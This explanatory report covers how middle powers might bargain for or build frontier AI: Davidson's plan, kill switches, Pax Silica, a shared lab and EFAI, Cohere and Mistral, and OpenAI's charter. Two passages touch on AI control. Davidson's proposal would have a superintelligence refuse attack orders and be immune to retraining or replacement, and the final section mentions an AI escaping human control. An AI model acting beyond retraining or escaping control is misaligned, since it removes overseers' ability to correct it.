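The American lead depends on foreign suppliers. Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment used to produce them. Anton Leicht argued in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) that a middle power should be so deeply embedded in a superpower's supply chains or alliances that cutting it off would do the superpower too much harm. He added that it must be trustworthy, with secure data centres and strict export rules, or the superpower will not want to share its best models.

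Britain is attempting something similar. The minister told the Lords that the government wants to bring to the table "technologies that no one else can do without". It is spending £1.1 billion on AI hardware, including up to £400 million to buy new kinds of chips, and £500 million on British AI firms. Britain is planning to gain leverage in future, which suggests that it does not yet have enough.

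How quickly the leverage works depends on what the follower withholds. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, new American data centres would have none to install within months, but if the Netherlands stopped shipping machines, existing chip factories would keep producing for some time. Either way, the chips already installed would keep running, and their owners typically replace them only every three to six years. A leader close to a decisive strategic advantage might accept an embargo that would have ruined it a few years earlier.

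The suppliers would also have to act together. If the Netherlands held back its machines while Taiwan and South Korea kept shipping chips, the United States could manage for a while and offer the Dutch a generous separate deal to give in. A supplier with a near-monopoly can do serious damage alone, but it also faces all of the retaliation.

### Davidson's two-stage plan

Tom Davidson combines most of these ideas into one strategy in a post for the research organisation Forethought. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the United States to become overwhelmingly rich and powerful as a result. He thinks middle powers would find it very hard to catch up by building frontier AI themselves. Their advantage is that the United States needs their help to beat China, and his plan is to make sure they get something in return.

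In the first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military power as they can. Above all, they insist on access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces. To secure this access, they host data centres, invest in the developers, use a lot of American AI and support American foreign policy. They also build up industries that AI makes more valuable, such as robots, batteries and semiconductors.

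Davidson hopes that access alone might be enough. An AI model produces little without factories, workers, experts and established brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies also compete on price, much of the profit from AI should go to the people who own these. The argument weakens if AI and robots can replace the factories' workers and experts, or if only one or two AI companies are left competing. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors worry that if AI moves income from workers to companies that pay their taxes elsewhere, a state that only imports AI could lose much of its tax revenue.

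Davidson wants middle powers to have two threats ready in case the United States refuses access anyway. The first is to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Later, once governments fully understood the stakes, they would ask for kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project.

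The second stage applies if the first fails and the United States is on course to dominate everyone. Middle powers would first demand a pause in AI development, and would also demand that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. Davidson thinks either stage would be enough if it succeeded, and that the demands should start now because middle powers lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead.

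### Which threats are credible

A threat to turn to China would worry Washington if it came from states that supply AI chips or chipmaking machines. China most needs these from abroad, since it probably made between 1 and 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. But the states that have them are badly placed to change sides. Taiwan cannot plausibly arm the government that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops. The Netherlands is freer, but it relies on the American guarantee to NATO. Britain and Canada could switch with less danger to the balance of power in Asia, so their threats would worry Washington less. Davidson himself describes the idea as far outside what governments would now consider.

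A follower would also gain less from changing sides than it seems, because anyone can already download China's open-weight models without promising Beijing anything. A defector would want China's best future models, which Chinese companies may no longer publish, and would then depend on China's goodwill instead of America's.

A smaller version of the threat is more believable. American limits on chipmaking equipment for China work poorly unless the Netherlands and Japan impose similar ones. Either country could relax its own limits a little after a cut-off and tighten them again when access returned. This would annoy Washington without ending the alliance, so a government might do it.

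Kill switches have more serious problems. The United States would have to agree to install them, which would let foreign governments destroy computers on which its largest technology companies are spending some $670 billion this year. Its allies would need to be sure that nobody had disabled the switches, even after the United States had a superintelligence that could help disable them. Everyone would need to be sure that neither China nor a criminal group could set them off.

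The punishment is also too severe for most offences. No ally would have blown up American data centres over a suspension that lasted less than three weeks. The United States could impose several short or partial suspensions, none serious enough to justify using the switch. An ally that did use it would also destroy its own access. A switch that only slowed the computers would be easier to use, and Washington might find it slightly easier to accept.

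One reader of Davidson's post suggested that Britain could take over two British companies, Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm. Threatening this would give Britain some leverage, but a takeover would not give it Google's computing power, most of which is presumably abroad, and DeepMind's researchers could leave.

The demand for a superintelligence that refuses to attack other states may be the hardest to win. Davidson acknowledges that the promise binds the United States only if no future government can retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the computers it runs on, which means permanently giving up military and political power to a machine. He compares checking such an arrangement to predicting "who would win this civil war". The American government has also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous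 weapons. If it resents limits set by an American company, it is unlikely to accept stricter ones from other countries. Davidson's smaller requests, such as publishing the rules that government AI systems follow and designing military AI to obey international law, have a better chance while the allies still have something to trade.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

The United States and China are now both trying to organise the states that depend on them. The American initiative, Pax Silica, aims to secure the AI supply chain and offers its members investment and technology partnerships. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation has 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, and offers cheaper models and a voice in setting standards. According to researchers cited by Business Standard, China has also supported projects that use or enable AI in at least 77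 low- and middle-income countries.

Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks in the summer of 2026. It has minerals, cheap electricity and a deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion for a "data centre valley", as well as record Chinese investment. Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to work with both sides. Singapore is considering membership while Anthropic sets up an office there. The Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, although Saudi Arabia is also buying Nvidia's chips.

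The State Department has warned that any member of Pax Silica that takes a substantial part in rival efforts to shape superintelligence will no longer count as trusted. China presents its own organisation as open to all. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Business Standard that the difference is partly tactical, because the United States already has a network of allies while China has to win countries over. He thinks this gives power to "swing countries".

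Leicht had anticipated much of this in 2025. He argued that middle powers could buy from both superpowers if both treated AI as a product to sell, but would have to pick a patron if both withheld their best models. He thought the hardest case for middle powers was one in which the United States restricted its models while China gave slightly weaker ones away. A state that chose the Chinese models might do well for years, then find that an ability restricted by the United States had become essential to its security when it was too late to change sides. The June cut-off and the Chinese models published since then look most like this third case, even though the United States soon reversed the cut-off.

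Hedging makes sense for a state mainly concerned with growth, because it costs little and limits the damage if either supplier cuts the state off. It is a weaker defence against an attack that only the best model could prevent, because the second supplier's model may not be good enough. Close allies such as Britain, Germany and Japan have more reason to stay with the United States. Advocates of a treaty among middle powers call this bet on the leader's goodwill the "Vassal's Wager". Japan may still use Chinese models for low-risk work. If Washington enforces its rule, Kazakhstan will have to choose between its place in Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation it helped found.

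## Plans for a shared frontier AI laboratory

Middle powers that rely on American or Chinese models can lose access to them, and hardly any could afford to build a frontier model alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argued that several could build one together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo, whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Days after the American government cut off Fable 5, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. On 2 December 2026, seven European governments launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with more than €1 billion in resources.

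| | Oxford blueprint | The Moonshot | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Left open | EU, Canada and Australia; perhaps Britain, Japan and South Korea later | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland |
| Budget | No total, but tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | About $500 billion over four years | Over €1 billion in the first phase |
| Computing power | Public supercomputers, then five sites with over 100,000 chips each | About 3 million chips | 100 million GPU-hours a year, under study |
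| Staff | No number | About 3,150 | No number yet |
| Governance | Oversight by member states, independent management | A company with strong founders, and a senior liaison official from each state | A non-profit company owned by a consortium of states |
| Timetable | As soon as possible | A frontier model about two years after launch | Operations from the second quarter of 2027 |

### Why states can share the cost of training

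The main economic argument that Abecassis and colleagues make for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. If a training run costs $6 billion, six equal partners pay $1 billion each, and each gets the whole model. The cost of running the model rises with use, so each country can pay for its own users.

They project how fast the cost will rise, starting from Epoch AI's estimates for two models made by the American company xAI. Grok 4 cost $480 million to train, and the computers for Grok 3 cost $3 billion.

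| Year | Leading training run ($ billion) | Leading computing cluster ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

The first column of costs assumes growth of 2.4 times a year and leaves out salaries. A leading laboratory may also pay for several runs or clusters in one year. Other forecasts are much higher. According to the memo, Dario Amodei expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. *Frontier AI initiative*, a briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that development costs grow 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a run that cost $480 million in 2025 would cost about $21 billion in 2028.

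Abecassis and his co-authors think a partnership could spend less than the Americans by choosing its research directions well. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets but did not reach it. These companies are therefore better evidence that a smaller budget can support a fast follower than that it can support a frontier laboratory. The memo also suggests that further progress may need new algorithms as well as more chips. Leicht accepts this as one bet among several, but doubts the project can rely on it alone. If a better method exists, he thinks an American laboratory with far more chips and researchers will probably find it.

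### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht bases his estimate on the computing power that one large American laboratory plans to install. The shared laboratory would need fewer chips to serve customers, because it would have few at first, but it might need more for research. He estimates that it would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. He gives his other costs at various points in the essay, and together they come close to his total.

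| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275 to 300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industry on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers at the start | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486 to 511 |

He says he is no expert on data centres and trusts only the order of magnitude of his estimate. Some of the smaller items look rough. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year each, but four years of those salaries would come to at most $4.8 billion. His $3 billion for electricity would last about a year at full power if a megawatt-hour costs $60. Neither error matters much, because chips and data centres make up more than half of the total.

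The $80 billion would pay for things like cheaper electricity for households and factories, money for regions that host data centres, and compensation for people the project harms. Leicht calls it a package of bribes, though he thinks several governments might want to spend the money anyway. He expects support to fade after the launch, as people begin to blame AI for lost jobs and other harms.

The EU, Canada and Australia together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be about half a percent of their output. They could afford that in an emergency, but it is far beyond anything Europe has planned. In November 2026 the EU announced a fund for critical technologies with a target of €50 billion, according to WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026). That is little more than a tenth of Leicht's figure, and it would have to cover quantum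 computing and other fields as well as AI.

Time may be a bigger problem than money. Leicht hopes to have a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of switching on the first clusters, and a frontier model about two years after launch. But a British data centre usually takes 34 months to start running after approval, and a German one 42. Leicht responds that Germany built liquefied gas terminals in ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. But a one-gigawatt cluster is harder to build than a gas terminal, and Germany was then facing a winter without enough fuel.

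If construction takes the usual time, the laboratory would have to train its first frontier model on rented computers. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one large cluster. Leicht's $25 billion budget for the early period would rent a similar cluster for at most 20 months, and he also wants to use that money to take over public supercomputers.

### What the laboratory would still need from the Americans

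A laboratory meant to make its members independent of the United States would have to start by buying American chips. Abecassis and colleagues assume in a note that sales will continue. Leicht thinks Washington could easily stop the sales, because nearly all the chips come through one American company and American customers would gladly buy them instead.

He proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked chip sales to the coalition, the coalition would hold back chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. Washington would have to concede less than under most such proposals, since it would only have to let Nvidia keep selling to a customer. Nvidia would also have a strong reason to lobby for the coalition, because it needs the coalition's customers and chipmaking machines.

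Leicht thinks this might work because the Americans would probably not take a European project seriously enough to risk their own supply chain over it. That protection would weaken as the project succeeded, so the coalition should buy as many chips as it can early. Leicht admits that if the coalition uses the threat of withholding machines to protect its chip supply, it can't also use that threat to bargain for access to American models.

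The laboratory would also have to hire people who have recently worked at the leading American companies. They know unpublished techniques, and Leicht describes hiring them as a mostly legal form of industrial espionage. This kind of hiring may not work for much longer, because the companies are dividing their research into separate compartments and relying more on AI agents, which rivals cannot hire away. Leicht would offer seven founders hundreds of millions of dollars each. All recruits would need more cash than American companies pay, because the laboratory could not promise them shares that might multiply in value.

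Abecassis and his co-authors are more optimistic about recruitment. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning work in or come from countries other than the United States and China, and they think good salaries, large computers and a commitment to responsible AI would bring many of these researchers home. But the figure is weak evidence of how many would move, because it includes people who left home decades ago and now run American research teams. A much-cited academic may also never have trained a frontier model.

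AI agents would be harder for the shared laboratory to obtain than human staff. Leicht expects agents to do most of the work at a leading laboratory by 2027, but the shared laboratory would have none of its own at first, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building competing ones. Leicht suggests paying another company about $3 billion for agents over the first 18 months, or offering to run American agents on the coalition's chips.

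### Who would join, and who might leave

Leicht wants a coalition of democracies large enough to pay for the project and withstand American pressure over trade and defence. Europe has money and industry but no frontier laboratory and too few chips. Canada and Britain have researchers, Japan and South Korea make parts of the chip supply chain, and Australia, Canada and Norway have good sites for data centres. A coalition of all of them would be the strongest.

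He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American protection and want to preserve their relations with Washington. Including them anyway is risky, since a member that leaves halfway takes away something the others were counting on. He therefore proposes a core of the EU, Canada and Australia. Others could join later at a higher price if American policy got worse. States outside the core could also pay for guaranteed access to the models, but without a full vote.

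Even the core would be vulnerable to side offers. In Leicht's example, the United States offers Britain large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, terms most middle powers would welcome. Washington would need to make such an offer only to the member whose departure would do the most damage. It could also approach the EU's 27 governments one at a time. A government might join the coalition partly in the hope of getting one of these offers.

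Leicht's solution is for members to irreversibly hand over most of their money, staff and access to infrastructure at the start. Suppose a government has promised $60 billion in four equal yearly payments, and after the first payment the United States offers it a deal worth $20 billion to leave. Leaving would gain it $20 billion and save it the remaining $45 billion, so it will stay only if it values its place in the project at more than $65 billion. If it had paid all $60 billion at the start, leaving would gain it only $20 billion, and the other members would keep its money.

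He would also stop governments from selling their shares in the laboratory too early. The Ariane agreement restricted withdrawal in a similar way.

Money is the easiest resource to commit in this way, because researchers can resign and a government can shut down a data centre on its own territory whatever it has signed. But a large payment at the start makes governments more reluctant to join, because they have to pay before they know whether the partners can work together or the laboratory can hire good staff. Leicht's rule would probably produce a smaller but more reliable coalition.

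### Who would run it and who would hold the model

Abecassis and his co-authors want the member states to supervise the laboratory and leave daily decisions to its managers. The laboratory would have fewer main sites than members, so that enough researchers work in the same place. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and might get rights to use the results in proportion to their contributions. The proposal leaves the details, including how much each member pays, to the founding governments.

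Management would be even more independent in Leicht's plan. A small group of founders would run the laboratory like a private company, and it would absorb the useful parts of firms such as Mistral and Cohere without keeping their structures. Each government would appoint a "project czar" of ministerial or similar rank, with a team of experts, to handle relations between the laboratory and the state. The czars would take no part in the technical work. This is closer to Ariane and Airbus, where one organisation had authority over the design, than to Europa.

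Neither plan settles who would hold the finished model. The Oxford memo allows for licences to members, a central organisation that runs the model for everyone, or open publication. These options would protect members to very different degrees. If the model runs only on computers in France, Canada has replaced its dependence on the United States with dependence on France. If every member gets a copy, no partner can cut another off, but a spy could steal the model from more places. The memo argues that a partnership is less likely than a single state to withhold a model from others, because its members want different things. That would somewhat reassure a small member, though it would still need its own copy to be safe.

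### What the seven European states have agreed

EFAI is much smaller than either proposal. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announces a laboratory that combines public computing power with private investment. Libnanews reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and that the founders include the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Part of the €800 million will come as computing time and engineering help, and the founders have not said how much will be cash. Leicht's budget is roughly 400 times EFAI's announced resources.

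The states plan to pool their computing time through a European consortium, which will own the laboratory. The laboratory will be a non-profit company that hires the researchers, chooses the projects and divides the computing time among them. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's director and first research subjects. The committee includes Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network and, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, the Polish computer scientist Piotr Sankowski.

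EFAI appears to have grown out of the similarly named European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the European Commission announced in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the initiative was due to start in late March 2026. If they are the same project, it launched eight months late and will begin operations about a year and a half after the announcement. If frontier capability doubles every four months, it will grow at least sixteen-fold in that time.

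The governments have not yet given EFAI its public computing time either. They are considering 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, a little under half of the 24,000 in the German supercomputer Jupiter.

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of the peak speed of an H100. The yearly total is then:

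10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. EFAI would need its entire allowance for three and a half years to repeat that run. A year's allowance is about twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5, but a laboratory needs most of its computing power for experiments. If EFAI set aside a fifth of its allowance for one large training run each year, that run would use less than half the computing power estimated for GPT-5's.

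The real figure could be higher if AMD and Schwarz Digits contribute a lot of their own computing time, or lower if some of the public chips are slower than an H100. Libnanews points out that the hours are also less useful if the laboratory cannot get enough chips in one place at the same time. The allowance would stay the same for five years, while the cost of a leading run rises almost fourteen-fold between 2025 and 2028 in the Oxford projection.

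These numbers compare scale and do not predict whether EFAI will succeed, because it mainly aims to find new research directions, and a small institute can make an important discovery without the world's largest computer. It plans to work on models that predict how physical scenes change, new ways for machines to learn, simulation, and tools for scientific research. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the aim as frontier models that reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, but the plans Libnanews reports are closer to those of a research institute.

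Such a discovery might not protect the states that paid for it. EFAI intends to practise open science but has not chosen the licences for its results. If it published a better training method, the American companies could immediately apply it on far more chips. CFG wanted the earlier initiative to do security-sensitive research under careful protection. That would give Europe a better chance of using a discovery first but be harder to combine with the openness that attracts academics.

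### When Europe will have the chips

Abecassis et al. expected Europe to have five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The EU did not open the competition to build them until 30 July 2026. It now wants seven sites and hopes to raise over €30 billion in public and private money (Shelton, 2026, *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*). The Good Lobby, a campaign group, expects the EU to choose the winners early in 2027 and construction to begin that year. At Germany's usual pace, a site approved then would get its first chips running in the second half of 2030.

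Some sites will also be smaller than the memo assumed. Three must at first install up to twice as many chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI centre, according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. If that centre is Jupiter, this means up to 48,000 chips each. The EU has signed letters of intent for hardware with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, so Washington could still stop the supply.

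A shared laboratory would also have to compete for whatever computing capacity Europe builds. In June 2026 the Commission chose a group led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages (Pala 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The group gets up to 2.5 percent of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year (aicentral, *Sovereign Compute*). Several medium-sized projects do not amount to one frontier laboratory, though each award may be reasonable. Leicht complains that the Commission took good ideas, including the gigafactories and the frontier initiative, and made them too small to matter.

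### Whether to build a laboratory or use other people's models

Leicht himself thinks middle powers should normally buy AI and focus on using it well. For most purposes, a hospital or a car factory gains as much from a rented model as from a European one, and a government can spend the $500 billion it saves on helping its industries adopt AI. European companies are already starting to focus on industrial uses. At the Paris summit where the seven states launched EFAI, BMW, Siemens and Mistral promised to develop AI models for designing and testing vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

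Abecassis and his co-authors reply that successful adoption makes a country more dependent. A hospital that plans every operation with an American model would lose more if access were cut off than one that rarely uses it. But a country that refuses to adopt AI would fall behind in wealth and military strength. They think a shared laboratory is the only way to avoid both problems.

The case for the laboratory depends on how likely a lasting cut-off is and how much harm it would do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a cut-off would cost the coalition $5 trillion and that a successful shared laboratory would prevent the whole loss. If success were certain, spending $500 billion on the laboratory would be worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off exceeded 10 percent. If the laboratory had only a one-in-four chance of reaching the frontier in time, that threshold would rise to 40 percent. People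 who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about the laboratory if they differ on its chance of success.

Sceptics also point out that the largest American technology companies are spending more on computing this year than Leicht's project would spend in total over four years. Leicht answers that the companies need much of that capacity to serve billions of customers, which the laboratory would not have to do. This is a good answer for the first model, but customers also pay for the next one, and Leicht thinks a model would stay at the frontier for only about three months. After that, the laboratory would have to find customers quickly or ask the treasuries for more money.

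He suggests that governments could push their own companies to use the laboratory's models even where American ones are available. This would bring in revenue, but if the models were worse, companies that had to use them would become less competitive. A laboratory that mainly serves governments and armed forces would avoid that problem but would need permanent public funding, as a defence contractor does.

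### Whether a smaller laboratory is worth having

Leicht thinks a project that misses the frontier would fail as a defence, because a fast follower depends on the United States releasing its best models. He sees little need for the laboratory if the United States keeps selling them. He therefore rejects any compromise that would save money by making the project less ambitious, although he does not object to private companies that follow a few months behind.

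The Oxford paper says that even if the partnership fell short, it would bring researchers home, produce useful data and computers, and make governments better at using AI. But it also says that only frontier-level models would reduce members' exposure to dependency and weakness. So the two sides mostly agree about defence, and EFAI at its present size has to be judged on its other benefits.

Leicht probably goes too far in calling anything short of the frontier worthless for defence. A state can still use a six-month-old model to find many of the flaws in its own software, and a team that has built such a model can catch up faster than a team starting from nothing. But Chinese open-weight models already let states find these flaws for free, so a European lab behind the frontier would have to justify its cost mainly by the head start it gives its team in catching up, or by its value to states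 that do not trust Chinese models.

Leicht expects governments to keep negotiating for access rather than build his laboratory, because building it would mean asking cautious finance ministries to stake $500 billion on a technical bet. In *The Future's Not Set*, the writer guywj praised the essay but worried that the laboratory's price would become an excuse for doing nothing. He proposed that middle powers first form a coalition to bargain for access to American models, combining Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment and other contributions. If the bargaining failed but the coalition held, its members could then build the laboratory together.

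guywj admits that the Netherlands has gained almost nothing from being the only source of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The United States could retaliate against it in too many other areas, such as defence and trade. He hopes that a group could withstand more pressure than one country can. It could still break up in the same way as Leicht's coalition, if Washington made separate offers to its members, but they would not have spent $500 billion by then.

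Bargaining first is cheaper but takes time. During two years of talks, American companies might close off research that new recruits could otherwise have brought with them, and the United States might find other suppliers for some of what the coalition was withholding. Governments could reduce these risks by preparing for the laboratory during the talks. Approving data centre sites, securing electricity and approaching possible founders would cost little compared with buying 3 million chips.

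Bargaining would also test who is willing to join. It depends on South Korea and Japan more than Leicht's laboratory does, because they make much of what the coalition would threaten to withhold. If they would not even bargain alongside Europe, Canada and Australia, the coalition could not count on them for a laboratory that Washington might oppose for years.

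## What companies behind the frontier do

Cohere in Toronto and Mistral in Paris are far behind OpenAI and Anthropic, though Fortune (2026) counts them among the few prominent developers of large AI models outside the United States and China. Schwarz Group, the German retailer whose computing arm helped found EFAI, is also Cohere's lead investor. Unlike a government, a company that falls behind can merge with a competitor, sell shares in itself, or close its research and rent its computers to the leader.

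### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

On 24 April 2026 Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha announced that they would merge. In Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026), they promised to pool engineers and computing power to develop frontier models faster. Aleph Alpha had close ties to German public bodies, but it had already stopped competing to build large language models, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. In BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*, a source said that Cohere was really buying the smaller company. The merged firm will keep Cohere's name and have more than 1,000 staff, about a third of the number in Leicht's plan for a shared laboratory.

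A merger can pool resources more completely than a treaty, because one management controls all the money, staff and computers. But the governments that back Cohere want something in return, much as ESRO's members wanted contracts for their own firms. Canada agreed in October to invest up to C$1.6 billion in stages, on conditions listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there, and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing there by 2030.

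Germany is taking a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, with far-reaching special rights, and is considering a larger one. In return, Cohere has promised to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany, according to finanzen.at's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026). The company can satisfy both the Canadian and German governments while it is growing. That would be harder if it had to cut staff or could afford only one large data centre.

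The merger has also been slow. It needed approval from Aleph Alpha's shareholders and from regulators, and in November BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) described it as in its final stages. If frontier capability doubles every four months, it roughly tripled while the two companies waited. The governments behind Ariane took nine months to go from proposal to signed agreement, so the companies were not dramatically faster.

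### What the merged company can train

Cohere (2026) says it will spend part of its latest funding round on the computers it needs to train "frontier-level enterprise models". It hopes to raise up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion). *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere would not say how much investors had committed, though its finance chief told Bloomberg it was "most of it". The table compares these sums with the costs that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2027 and the rent that Anthropic pays xAI.

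| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing that Cohere must pay for in Canada by 2030, at minimum | 1.2 |
| One month's rent for Anthropic's cluster at xAI | 1.25 |
| Leading training run in 2027 | 2.8 |
| Cohere's funding round, if it reaches its target | 5 |
| Leading computing cluster in 2027 | 10.8 |

Cohere could in principle pay for one leading training run in 2027, which would leave it $2.2 billion for salaries, customers and the experiments that must come before the run. It could not afford another in 2028, when the projected cost is $6.6 billion. The merged company can therefore train good models of moderate size, but it can't stay at the frontier without many times more money.

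Cohere has so far not tried to match the frontier. Its co-founder Nick Frosst has said that it is not pursuing artificial general intelligence (BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric*) and that it has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors (BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*, 2026). Its Command A models run on just two GPUs. Two H100 GPUs have 160 gigabytes of memory between them, so at one byte per parameter they can hold a model of at most 160 billion parameters, and in practice fewer, because the model also needs working memory. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and would need at least 13 H100s.

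Small models do have one advantage: customers worried about being cut off can run them on their own computers. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, says the company cannot see the data that passes through these models or shut them down. An order like the one against Fable 5 could not have stopped a model already running inside a Canadian bank, but the bank would still depend on foreign chips and on Cohere for better versions.

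Companies behind the frontier have less to offer a government that wants to find software flaws before its enemies do, because it needs the most capable model it can get. Cohere recently bought Aisle, whose 50 staff build systems that find and repair such flaws automatically. Specialised tools like these may partly make up for a weaker model.

### Mistral's industrial investors

In September 2026 a funding round led by Samsung valued Mistral at €21 billion (about $25 billion), according to Digital Journal's *French AI firm Mistral valued at 21 bn euros after latest funding* (2026). A year earlier, a round led by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, had valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Mistral works with manufacturers such as BMW and Siemens, which can supply engineering data and buy the finished models.

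Samsung makes memory chips and ASML makes the machines that chip factories need, so both earn more if many companies buy AI hardware. Nvidia, which has invested in Cohere, is in the same position. These suppliers probably don't want to have only two or three huge customers who can dictate prices, so they have a reason to keep followers in business. But they earn far more from the leaders, so a follower can't expect them to take its side in a dispute.

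Outside capital also costs a follower more than it costs the leader. Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion (Nichols 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). It could therefore raise $5 billion by selling about half a percent of itself, while Mistral would have to sell a fifth. Even Mistral's entire value would cover less than a tenth of the chips and data centres in Leicht's plan. Mistral's investors also expect a return, so it has to put most of its effort into products that sell.

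### xAI rents its computers to Anthropic

Anthropic rents xAI's cluster for $15 billion a year. Cohere's annual recurring revenue in 2025 was reportedly $240 million, about a sixtieth of that. A laboratory with many chips and few customers may therefore earn more by renting them out than by competing, and leaving them idle while its own models catch up would be expensive.

The deal is limited evidence that being in second place is unprofitable, because xAI can keep training models on its other computers and spend the rent on newer ones. It may simply have built more capacity than it could use. The price does suggest that Anthropic expected to earn more from those chips than xAI could.

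The arrangement suits both companies but is bad for everyone else behind the leader. Anthropic can run more experiments and serve more customers, while a competitor has less computing power for its own models. A government afraid of the leader would probably not make the same trade. It might want to outbid Anthropic for the cluster, since Leicht's shared laboratory would need to rent one like it in its first years.

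### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI went further on paper, promising in its April 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

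If the promise worked, the leader would have one fewer competitor to outrun, and OpenAI's researchers and computers could help make the leader's system safe.

But OpenAI decides whether the other project is close enough and safe enough, and it has strong reasons to say no. Saying yes would mean admitting that it was losing and trusting a rival's judgement on safety. The promise also has little effect if two laboratories are level, since both could be two years from success with neither clearly ahead. OpenAI is now one of the leaders, so it can reasonably say that the condition has not been met.

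No public record shows OpenAI invoking the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when, according to press reports, its board approached Anthropic about a merger after dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. The companies did not merge, and OpenAI was the leader at the time. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. Investors who have paid for a share of its future profits would probably fight any attempt to hand its work to a competitor. An outsider probably could not make OpenAI keep the promise.

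Lagging powers might not want OpenAI to stop competing and help Anthropic. They might get a safer system but face a much stronger monopoly, and Davidson's hope that middle powers could live well by buying AI depends on several companies competing on price.

### Pausing from behind

A trailing laboratory could also stop competing without helping a rival. The argument is that a laboratory that will lose anyway should try to make the race safer. Leaders hurry partly because followers are close, so if the nearest follower pauses, the leader can still finish first after taking some time to check that its AI will stay under human control.

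Pausing makes sense for the follower only if it has almost no chance of winning and would rather see the leader win than see an AI escape control. Second place must also be worth little, because if a slightly weaker superintelligence would still be a good defence, the follower should keep building one. The leader must be able to verify the pause, believe that going slower reduces the danger, and be confident that it could restart in time if the follower did.

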